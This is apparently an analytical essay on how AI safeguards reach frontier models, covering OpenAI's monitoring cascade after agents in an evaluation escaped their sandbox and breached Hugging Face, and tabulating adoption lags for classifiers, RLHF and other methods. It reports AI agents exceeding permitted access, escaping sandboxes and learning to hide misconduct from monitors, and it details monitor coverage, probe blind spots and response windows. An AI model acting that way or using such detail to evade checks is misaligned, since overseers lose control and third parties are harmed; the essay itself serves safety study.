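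Other protections were missing too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ordinary ChatGPT's system prompt and supporting software. OpenAI also ran auto-review on recorded trajectories from the incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trajectory. OpenAI designed both tests after it knew what had gone wrong, but the results suggest that its existing safeguards would have helped if they had been on.

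Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through a shared system and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In June, at least, detection worked, but people made the wrong decision about how to respond.

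### Monitoring training and evaluation

In August, OpenAI changed what its monitors cover and the rules for responding to them. It began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical cyberattack capabilities, it required monitoring for every use of the model with tools, including ordinary inference.

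Under another rule new in August, staff must pause the activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they can show that the alarm is false. In June, staff saw an alarm but didn't find enough reason to stop. OpenAI also aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a concern. If both steps take the full time, an agent can continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble.

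OpenAI's August system, which checks every token with activation probes, uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, far above the 1% or so that Anthropic estimates for its newest constitutional classifiers. The difference isn't surprising, because the classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators read tool actions, reasoning and long sequences of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The 20% is an average, and the share varies widely between workloads. It applies only to the inference OpenAI monitors, not to the company's total computing. OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

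OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested its research systems and expanded the monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's self-assessment is the closest thing it has described to OpenAI's monitors, but the results it has published mostly concern misuse by customers.

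### Four layers of checking

By October, OpenAI had arranged its monitors as a cascade of four layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activations | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
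| 1 | A reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation to test the evidence | Serious cases go to layer 3 or directly to people |
| 3 | Further automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | The transcript compared with network logs, other system records and past incidents | The system pages human responders |

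OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that produces false alarms. It includes the random 5% because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in Spanish. Suppose that the probes are completely blind to some kind of misbehaviour. Each time it happens, there is still a one in twenty chance that the reviewer model sees it. After $n$ separate occurrences, the chance that at least one has reached the reviewer is

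$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

The chance that the random sample includes at least one occurrence is about 51% after 14 occurrences and 90% after 45. The sample is therefore a good way to discover a habit, if the reviewer recognises it, but it would probably miss something an agent does only once. Reviewing it also takes a lot of work. If the probes flagged 2% of activity, the random sample would add 4.9%, making up more than two-thirds of what the reviewer read.

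Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason. Sending everything to a language model takes more compute, but it prevents activity from escaping review because the probes failed to detect it.

For these workloads, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Agents summarise because a long task eventually fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Diario TI reports that the reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, so a check at this point can cover details that the agent's summary may leave out. A single turn can still last a long time. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how much an agent could do before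 its first review.

The investigating agent exists partly because suspicious behaviour may be what the developer asked for. An agent that attacks a computer during a cybersecurity test could be doing its job or breaking out of the test, and a reviewer that sees only the recent conversation may not be able to tell which. The investigator can look up the purpose of the evaluation and reconstruct events from the beginning. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for cases that need someone to step in, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger. The third layer adds evidence from outside the transcript, such as network logs, which can show a connection that the agent's own account leaves out.

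The system's high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the work before anyone has looked at them.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as Astra. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads. OpenAI also monitors all internal Codex traffic.

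OpenAI gives outside customers a reduced version of this monitoring. For selected uses of its most capable models, it can pause a conversation and show the user what the monitor found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's human reviewers don't routinely see these cases, partly for privacy reasons. So the customer may be the one who decides what to do about a misbehaving agent. Customers often know best what the task was meant to involve, but they can't compare what happened with incidents elsewhere.

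If a monitor's findings affect the reward, a model in training may learn to hide misconduct from the monitor, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags an example, and keeps the example in the training data. The monitors also run separately from training, which can continue during an investigation. However, training may keep rewarding the flagged behaviour until people find another way to correct it.

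### A replay and a live catch

To test the October system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, which OpenAI believes would have been enough time to stop them.

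The replay shows that the monitors detect this incident, which is useful but fairly weak evidence that they would detect the next one. OpenAI explained in its August account that, while reviewing the training and evaluation records, it had improved the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour that occurred in the incident, so the monitor should be expected to detect it. The replay also ends with the alert, but the hardest part in June came afterwards, when responders let the evaluation continue. The August pause rule makes that less likely, but a recording can't test whether people will follow the rule.

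OpenAI found little evidence that these agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders of their tasks. The replay is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitors would work against a model that was trying to deceive them.

The September incident is better evidence because nobody knew it was coming, so the monitors had to pick it out from everything else happening that day. On the 20th, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

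One success doesn't show how often the system works. OpenAI knows about the September breach because the monitors caught it, and it may not know about breaches they missed. The model had already reached the internet when the alarm came, so monitoring shortened the incident but didn't prevent it. Eighteen minutes is much better than eleven days, but a faster or better-prepared agent could do considerable harm in that time.

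Measuring how often the system fails requires a deliberate search for failures. OpenAI says its tests include simulated attacks, audits of its internal traffic and red-teaming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay had been published when OpenAI announced it.

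### Planning for a model that may be misaligned

These monitors are part of a broader approach called AI control, in which developers assume that a model may be misaligned and examine what it could do without being caught or stopped. They make this assumption because they cannot yet reliably tell whether a model is aligned and want to be safe either way. They can do so without believing that their models are plotting against them, just as a bank can require two signatures for a large payment without suspecting any particular employee.

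What counts as a good safeguard depends on whether the developer assumes the model is misaligned. A system prompt instruction to stay within the task may work very well on a cooperative model that sometimes goes beyond its task, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it does. A developer who assumes misalignment can't count on the model to obey that instruction, so they rely on protections that limit the damage whatever the model intends.

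One safeguard is to limit what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. The company had previously relied on a sandbox that gave agents access to a shared internal service, which the agents used to get out. It now places separate barriers around the sandbox and the wider computing cluster, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out. Research tasks that need material from the web can use a controlled service that stores copies of pages.

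Monitoring and human review cover what access limits fail to prevent, and shutdown stops the activity they flag. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's off switch, Control Room, works within the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI has also been developing a way to end evaluations when the people it pages don't respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automation would remove the kind of human decision that went wrong in June, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive, because each one could interrupt a large training run.

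OpenAI uses all of these elements, but alongside control it counts alignment as one of its main safeguards and trains for it throughout development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case built on control would have to show that the safeguards hold even if the model is working against them. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, is due to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect it.

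The case is easiest to make while a model is confined to a research environment. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to much more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Agents need that access to be useful, so strict limits are impractical. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then depends more heavily on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, with particular attention to data leaks and attempts to get around security restrictions.

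## How long did each safeguard take to reach frontier models?

Anthropic published its paper on constitutional classifiers in January 2025 and put the classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May, about four months later. Researchers set out AI control in December 2023, and the earliest dated use of its main elements at a frontier developer came about 22 months later. Because these two external safeguards took such different amounts of time, it isn't obvious that external safeguards as a group reach frontier models sooner than changes to training do. Testing that claim requires a list of dates, which depend on what we count.

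### Which dates count

The adoption lag is the time from a technique's first public proposal to its first documented use on a deployed frontier model. The proposal is the first paper or post that describes the technique in roughly the form developers later used. Earlier related work doesn't count, because almost every safeguard has some. For example, research on detecting hate speech goes back at least to 2013, long before language models needed filtering.

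The use has to be real work, either for customers or for the developer's own employees. A laboratory test or a public challenge isn't enough. If a developer reveals in March that it has run a safeguard since October, the date of use is October. With $P$ for the date of the proposal and $U$ for the date of first use, the lag is

$$L = U - P$$

It is negative if the developer used the technique before publishing it, which happens more often than one might expect.

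### Filters that were running before the paper

In 2021 OpenAI offered GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, through an API, which let outside developers build the model into their own products. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, it listed a free content filter among the past year's improvements (OpenAI, 2021). Developers chose whether to use the filter. OpenAI also reviewed their products before they went live.

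Markov, Zhang and colleagues published the method nine months later in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI gave developers free access to the classifier through its Moderation endpoint. The researchers announced the endpoint and the paper together on 10 August in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022).

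OpenAI was already running earlier versions by then. To collect training examples, Markov and colleagues took random samples of real traffic, scored them with their latest moderation model and used the scores to choose which ones people should label. Random selection alone would have found few useful examples because harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Choosing examples with the model found up to 22 times more harmful text in rare categories. Models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were usually much longer. A company with a popular service therefore has a large advantage in building this kind of classifier, and it has probably been using a good one for a while before it publishes a paper about it.

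OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). At launch, ChatGPT used the Moderation API to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content (OpenAI, 2022). The lag from paper to service was just under four months if we treat the 2021 filter as a separate and less accurate system. If we count that filter as the same safeguard, it was in use before the paper appeared.

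Moderation classifiers have stayed in service since then. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed them, along with its general-purpose models, among the tools it used to monitor for abuse. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a later version, built on GPT-4o, that can also check images. OpenAI still offers the service free to developers.

The first use of Meta's Llama Guard on a frontier model is harder to date. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools enforced a fixed policy and treated a user's messages the same as a model's replies. They fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, on three-quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The classifier reads the safety policy as part of its input, so other developers can change the categories without retraining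 it. Meta released the weights in December 2023 for anyone to use and adapt, which dates the proposal but doesn't establish when Meta, or anyone else, first put the classifier around a frontier model.

### Constitutional classifiers, monitors and control

Constitutional classifiers have the firmest dates of any external safeguard. Anthropic announced the paper on 3 February 2025 and described the upcoming public challenge as a test to carry out before deploying the method in its production systems. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers checking the model's inputs and outputs in real time.

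Still, the four months cover only the last part of the work, because Anthropic had already tested the prototype and built the more practical version by the time the paper appeared. If an outside group had published only the idea, all of that work would still have remained.

The usual starting point for chain-of-thought monitoring is a paper OpenAI published in March 2025. A joint paper by researchers from several organisations followed in July. OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents in about October 2025, about seven months after the March paper.

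March 2025 is a debatable starting date, though. Researchers had suggested overseeing models through their written reasoning as early as 2022. The Frontier Model Forum also points to OpenAI's system card (the safety document released with a model) for o1, a 2024 reasoning model, which describes a way to look for deception in the model's chain of thought. If the system card counts as the first proposal, the lag was about a year. If it counts as a first use, OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought before it published the March paper. The table below uses March because that paper, like the later system, concerns agents that misbehave while carrying out tasks.

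OpenAI began to rely on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning about two months before the main measurements of such monitors were available. Those came in December 2025, when OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning.

The lag for AI control is the hardest to determine because the approach combines several measures, some of which, such as sandboxes, are older than the approach itself. Redwood Research, a non-profit, set out the approach in a December 2023 paper. OpenAI's internal monitoring combined two central elements of AI control, a model that reviews an agent's work and people who look at serious cases. The lag was 22 months if that monitoring counts as adoption, or 32 months if adoption came in August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its monitoring and pause rules. If adoption requires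 a safety case showing that the safeguards would hold against a model working to defeat them, it remains an aspiration at OpenAI.

### Methods that change the training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took 55 months to reach deployment, the longest of any technique in the record that developers eventually adopted. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions become the reward in training. The first paper on this method appeared in June 2017. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's API, and called this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product.

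Both ends of that period are open to argument. InstructGPT models had been on the API in a trial version since January 2021, but OpenAI had trained the early ones only on good answers that people had written, without the reward model. Even in January 2022, OpenAI noted that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one it had published. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* (Scale AI supplied some of OpenAI's human labellers) explains that a later model, davinci-002, learned from human demonstrations and from model answers that people had rated highly, and that OpenAI trained its successor, davinci-003, with true RLHF. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, certainly used the full method. If only the full method counts, the lag was 65 months.

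The starting date matters even more. The 2017 paper applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games, and there was no commercial language model to apply it to until 2020. OpenAI researchers published a version for summarising text in September 2020, only 16 months before January 2022. The lag for RLHF is therefore between 16 and 65 months, depending on the paper and model chosen.

The more recent training methods reached users much faster. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and launched Claude in March 2023. It has confirmed using the method to align Claude, but did not publish the principles until May 2023. The lag was three months, or five if the published principles count as the first documentation.

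OpenAI published the instruction hierarchy in April 2024. This method trains a model to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's, and both over text the model reads on a web page. OpenAI first used it in July in GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model. It reached a frontier model, o1, in December, eight months after the paper.

OpenAI also used deliberative alignment in o1. This method teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI published the paper about two weeks after releasing the full version of o1, so the lag was zero or slightly negative.

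### Proposals that are still waiting

Debate is the best-known alignment proposal with no documented use on a frontier model. Two models argue for different answers and a person or another model judges them, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot when someone is trying to point it out. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in May 2018. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed debate as a promising research direction, together with recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate increasingly complex behaviour. As of October 2026, more than eight years after the proposal, there appears to be no public record of a developer training a released frontier model through debate, though a developer could be using some version of it privately.

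The Frontier Model Forum also describes targeted unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as exploratory. It says that a small amount of further training may restore the knowledge, and that developers meanwhile rely more on measures they can implement and assess more reliably after deployment.

Some external proposals also have no documented use yet. The Forum's list of research directions includes filters that adjust to a user's history and methods for detecting when a model's written reasoning doesn't match its behaviour. It also includes real-time monitoring of a model's activations, which OpenAI had adopted in at least one form by August 2026, with the probes on its training runs. An entry of "no documented use" can therefore go out of date within a year or so.

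### The dates side by side

The table gives lags in whole months. A zero means the safeguard was in use by the time it was proposed.

| Technique | First public proposal | First documented use on a frontier model | Lag in months | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **External safeguards** | | | | |
| Moderation classifiers | August 2022 | November 2021: optional filter for GPT-3 developers | 0 | Markov and colleagues; OpenAI |
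| Llama Guard | December 2023 | No dated use | Unknown | Inan and colleagues |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025: Claude Opus 4 | 4 | Anthropic's paper; Anthropic |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | March 2025 | About October 2025: OpenAI's internal coding agents | 7 | OpenAI's paper and its account of March 2026 |
| AI control | December 2023 | About October 2025: monitoring and human review at OpenAI | 22 | Redwood Research's paper; OpenAI's account of March 2026 |
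| **Training-side techniques** | | | | |
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022: InstructGPT | 55 | OpenAI |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023: Claude | 3 | Anthropic's paper and product launch |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | December 2024: o1 | 8 | OpenAI's paper and o1's system card |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024: o1 | 0 | OpenAI's paper and o1's system card |
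| Debate | May 2018 | No public record by October 2026 | Over 100 | Original paper; Frontier Model Forum |

### Do external safeguards arrive sooner?

Among the techniques with a dated use, external safeguards reached frontier models about as quickly as training methods. The four external safeguards took 0, 4, 7 and 22 months, and the four training methods took 0, 3, 8 and 55. The median is 5.5 months in both groups. If we compare each external safeguard with each training method, the external safeguard was faster in eight of the 16 pairs and the training method in seven, with one tie.

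External safeguards took about 8 months on average to reach frontier models, against 16.5 months for training methods, but RLHF accounts for all of that difference. If we date RLHF from the 2020 paper on summarising text, the average for training methods falls to just under 7 months, slightly faster than external safeguards. The result depends on which RLHF paper counts as the first, so it is weak evidence that external safeguards reach deployment faster.

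External safeguards compare more favourably if we count how many proposals reached a frontier model within two years, because this test can include debate. All four external safeguards did, compared with three of the five training methods. We would expect this if external safeguards are easier to adopt, but only two of the nine techniques missed the two-year limit. If chance alone determined which two missed it, both would be training methods 28% of the time (10 of 36 possible pairs). AI control also met the limit by only two months, and only because we count the use of some of its elements.

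Who proposed each technique explains the record at least as well. Since late 2022, every technique in the table that a frontier developer proposed and then used took eight months or less, whether it was external or changed the training. The slowest in that period, AI control, came from outside the developers. With only one outside proposal, we can't say that its origin caused the delay. Even so, knowing only that a developer had invented a method for its own next model would have predicted its lag better than knowing only that it was external.

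A safeguard's first use also doesn't mean that it is used everywhere it is needed. About nine months after OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents, the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in still had no such monitors. A training method tends to reach more uses of a model at once, because the changed weights are present wherever the model runs.

### What distorts the record

The most serious distortion comes from developers choosing when to publish. Let $I$ be the date on which someone first had a workable version of the technique. The full time from invention to use is then

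$$U - I = L + (P - I)$$

The lag $L$ leaves out $P - I$, the time the technique spent in private. For deliberative alignment $L$ is zero, but OpenAI must have needed time to develop the method and train o1 with it. An independent group has more reason to publish early, so $P - I$ is probably shorter and the lag includes more of the work. Leaving out $P - I$ therefore makes methods from inside laboratories seem to have reached deployment faster than they did, and exaggerates the gap between them and AI control. This bias affects both external safeguards and training methods, since developers have published both kinds after the fact.

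Late disclosure, by contrast, can make the lag look longer. OpenAI described its internal coding monitor in March 2026, about five months after the monitor started running. A version of this table compiled in February 2026 would have included no documented use of chain-of-thought monitoring in service, and using the announcement date as the date of first use would have given a lag of 12 months instead of 7. Internal safeguards are especially prone to this problem because customers never see them. Other developers may well be running monitors today that they won't disclose until next year, if at all.

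The table includes external safeguards that developers use or that became well known. Many other ideas for filters and monitors have appeared in papers and gone no further, and counting them would bring the share of external safeguards deployed within two years below 100%. The table's training methods are also a selective group, with debate representing a much larger number of abandoned or unfinished ideas. A fairer comparison would track every safety proposal published in a past year, such as 2022. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a proposal, but success wouldn't determine which ones are included.

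The eight dated uses are not independent either. The same OpenAI monitoring system provides the end date for both chain-of-thought monitoring and AI control, and o1 provides the end date for two training methods. Six of the eight dates come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the table largely reflects what those two companies built and when they chose to write about it.

### Other developers

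Other companies have comparable safeguards, but their dates are less certain. Most of the safeguards below were publicly visible by the date given and may have been first used earlier.

Google's Gemini API had adjustable safety filters when it opened in December 2023, about two years after OpenAI offered its filter for GPT-3. Google has also released ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a leading example of models trained specifically to classify harmful content. As with Llama Guard, the release doesn't show what safeguards the company runs around its own models.

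Meta recommended filters before it released one. Inan and colleagues cite its 2023 guide to Llama 2, which advised developers to put guardrails on all inputs and outputs. Meta has since extended the idea to agents with AlignmentCheck, which checks an agent's chain of thought for signs that text planted by someone else has diverted it from the user's request. Because Meta released Llama 2 for others to run themselves, each operator decided whether to use a filter, so there may be no single date when Llama models gained this protection.

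xAI, which develops the Grok models, had described filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons by August 2025, in the model card for Grok 4. That is three months after Anthropic put constitutional classifiers around Claude Opus 4, and it concerns much the same danger. xAI gave far less detail, so it is difficult to tell how similar the filters are.

DeepSeek is the clearest Chinese example. In January 2025, when its chat service became popular abroad, users saw it begin to answer questions about politically sensitive subjects and then replace the text with a refusal. A model can't delete text it has already produced, so a separate check on the output must have removed it. The mechanism resembles Anthropic's output classifier, and DeepSeek was using it publicly four months before the release of Claude Opus 4. But its visible purpose was political censorship, and it isn't evidence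 of when DeepSeek began to filter for weapons or monitor its own agents.

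## Why were these safeguards adopted when they were?

One common explanation for fast adoption is that a developer can add an external safeguard without repeating any training. But Anthropic also had a policy restricting what it could release without stronger protections, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring a few weeks after its agents broke into another company. Several of these causes often applied to the same safeguard, so the most useful cases for separating their effects are those in which only some were present.

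### Was it the engineering?

The best-supported engineering advantage of external safeguards is that a developer can prepare them before the model they will protect is ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes paying attackers to test new classifiers around an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, before the company used them to protect Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, states that many safeguards carry over from one deployment to the next, so most deployments may need few new ones. By contrast, a developer that trains jailbreak resistance into a model has to repeat the training and the tests for the next model.

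We can only infer how much time developers save by adding a safeguard outside training. They fine-tune every new model anyway, so a method that changes only the fine-tuning can go into the next release. That wait can be short, since Opus 4 came out about three months after Sonnet 3.7. A method that changes the pretraining data would have to wait much longer, so working outside training should save the most time compared with changing pretraining. However, all the training methods with a dated first use change later stages of training.

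A second supposed advantage is that the protected model keeps all its capabilities in its weights, but customers can't use those capabilities when the system refuses a request. On difficult biology questions, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9% of harmless material in one test. A biologist who loses those answers finds the model less useful. Anthropic can limit who is affected. It exempts vetted organisations from certain classifiers, keeps monitoring their use, and can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. Making similar exceptions to trained refusals would usually take a second version of the model.

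Developers can also measure a safeguard's cost and false refusals in advance, as Anthropic did in the shadow deployment of its newer classifiers. Managers presumably agree more readily to a safeguard when they know how many customers it will inconvenience, but there is no public evidence that such measurements hastened the decision about Opus 4. A developer can also try a newly trained model on a small share of its traffic, but only after paying for the training.

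A company can retrain and test a safeguard within hours, but deploying it may take days. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from earlier attackers. The researchers split the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on them, which reduced the success rate of the later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. False alarms on biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, but putting it into service could add days. Anthropic planned for an ordinary repair to take one to ten days, and for an attack that required a new kind of defence to take weeks or months. Moving a threshold should be faster because it needs no training, though Anthropic gives no figure for it.

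The weakest of the engineering explanations is that a separate team can own the work. A small team can invent a classifier, but much of the company has to cooperate to deploy it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026 by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's safety policy, describes what running the classifiers required. Staff had to build them into the production systems, keep their running costs low, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Others handled customer complaints, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partner companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

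Anthropic's researchers also built the classifiers because their attempt to train jailbreak resistance into a model had failed. If it had worked, they might never have built them, however easy classifiers were to add.

### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More capable models needed stricter protections, and Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay their release if the protections weren't ready.

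Anthropic could not keep a model below a threshold by training it to refuse. A small amount of further training can remove refusals, so a model's level under the policy depended on its knowledge and abilities, regardless of whether it would refuse to use them. Refusals still counted as one of the protections for a deployed model.

By 2025, a model reached one of the thresholds for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold not to need the ASL-3 protections, but the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, the company decided to give its next, most advanced model those protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted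 them ready before a model needed them, and it expected to improve them through use.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still didn't know whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3, but could no longer rule it out, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level.

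This precaution was less optional than the word suggests. By Anthropic's own summary, its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The tests on Opus 4 left that in doubt, so keeping the old protections would have been hard to reconcile with the policy. The doubt remained more than nine months later, when, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a randomised controlled trial.

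### How the safeguards met the standard

ASL-3's deployment standard required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely routes by which a model could help someone build a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings, such as guarding against every conceivable route or stopping every attack, as out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Neither classifiers nor training could have met a standard that tolerated no such jailbreaks.

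Seven criteria filled in the standard. The last column of this table is an inference from their wording; the rest comes from Anthropic.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it relied on | Could training alone have met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Consultations with biosecurity and other experts | Doesn't apply |
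| Defence in depth | Each layer could catch attempts that got past the others | Real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, rewards for reported jailbreaks, intelligence on attackers | Unlikely, since all trained behaviour sits in the same weights |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Attacks during research and before release, then the continuing reward programme | Yes, if the training worked well enough |
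| Rapid remediation | It would find and fix jailbreaks promptly | New classifiers trained on variations of each jailbreak | Only if Anthropic could retrain and release the model quickly |
| Monitoring | It had specified what evidence would show that risk was acceptable, and would review it | Later review of conversations, the reward programme, intelligence on attackers | No |
| Trusted users | It had rules for relaxing the safeguards and other controls to compensate | Vetting and exemptions | Partly, with a second version of the model |
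| Third-party environments | The model met the other criteria on partners' platforms too | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere, with some differences in monitoring | Yes, because trained behaviour travels with the weights |

Anthropic's classifiers provided much of the protection, but the standard in force in May 2025 didn't mention classifiers. The only technique it gave as an example of defence in depth was "harm refusal techniques", a phrase the 2023 policy had used for training a model to refuse. In principle, Anthropic could have met part of the standard with better training. But it could hardly have met the monitoring criterion without watching the model in use, and patching a classifier was a far easier way to meet the rapid remediation criterion than retraining the model.

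The 2023 version had been more specific, calling for "classifiers or similar technologies" to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, in addition to refusal training. This was 16 months before the paper on constitutional classifiers. Anthropic was already using an ordinary classifier on Claude's prompts and answers, so the policy extended an existing practice.

Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also includes a non-binding plan from October 2024, more than three months before the paper appeared. The plan listed real-time classifiers for prompts and answers, including one that would update its score as the model wrote. Anthropic had therefore chosen this approach before publishing it, so the four-month lag from paper to product omits the time between that choice and the paper.

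The policy specified a result, and Anthropic chose the method that could achieve it soonest. But several criteria were easier to meet with safeguards outside the model, and the people who wrote them already had classifiers in mind.

### Did the policy change the timing?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* attributes the priority Anthropic's researchers gave to constitutional classifiers largely to the pressure the policy created to resist jailbreaks. Its author doubts that the company would have achieved the same robustness without a very similar policy. The author has a good view of how Anthropic set its priorities, but also helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and would naturally like it to have worked. Still, the post is frank about the policy's failures, and the author isn't sure that resisting these particular jailbreaks was worth all the effort.

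Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but added the classifiers only to Opus 4. It left Sonnet 4 under the lower safety standard because that model's improvements didn't approach the level of concern. The classifiers existed, the same staff could have installed them on Sonnet 4, and neither model needed retraining. If easy engineering had been enough to prompt adoption, Sonnet 4 should have had them too. Cost may explain part of the difference, since the same classifier adds proportionately more to the cost of running a cheaper model. But the capability threshold is the simplest explanation for why only Opus 4 got the protections.

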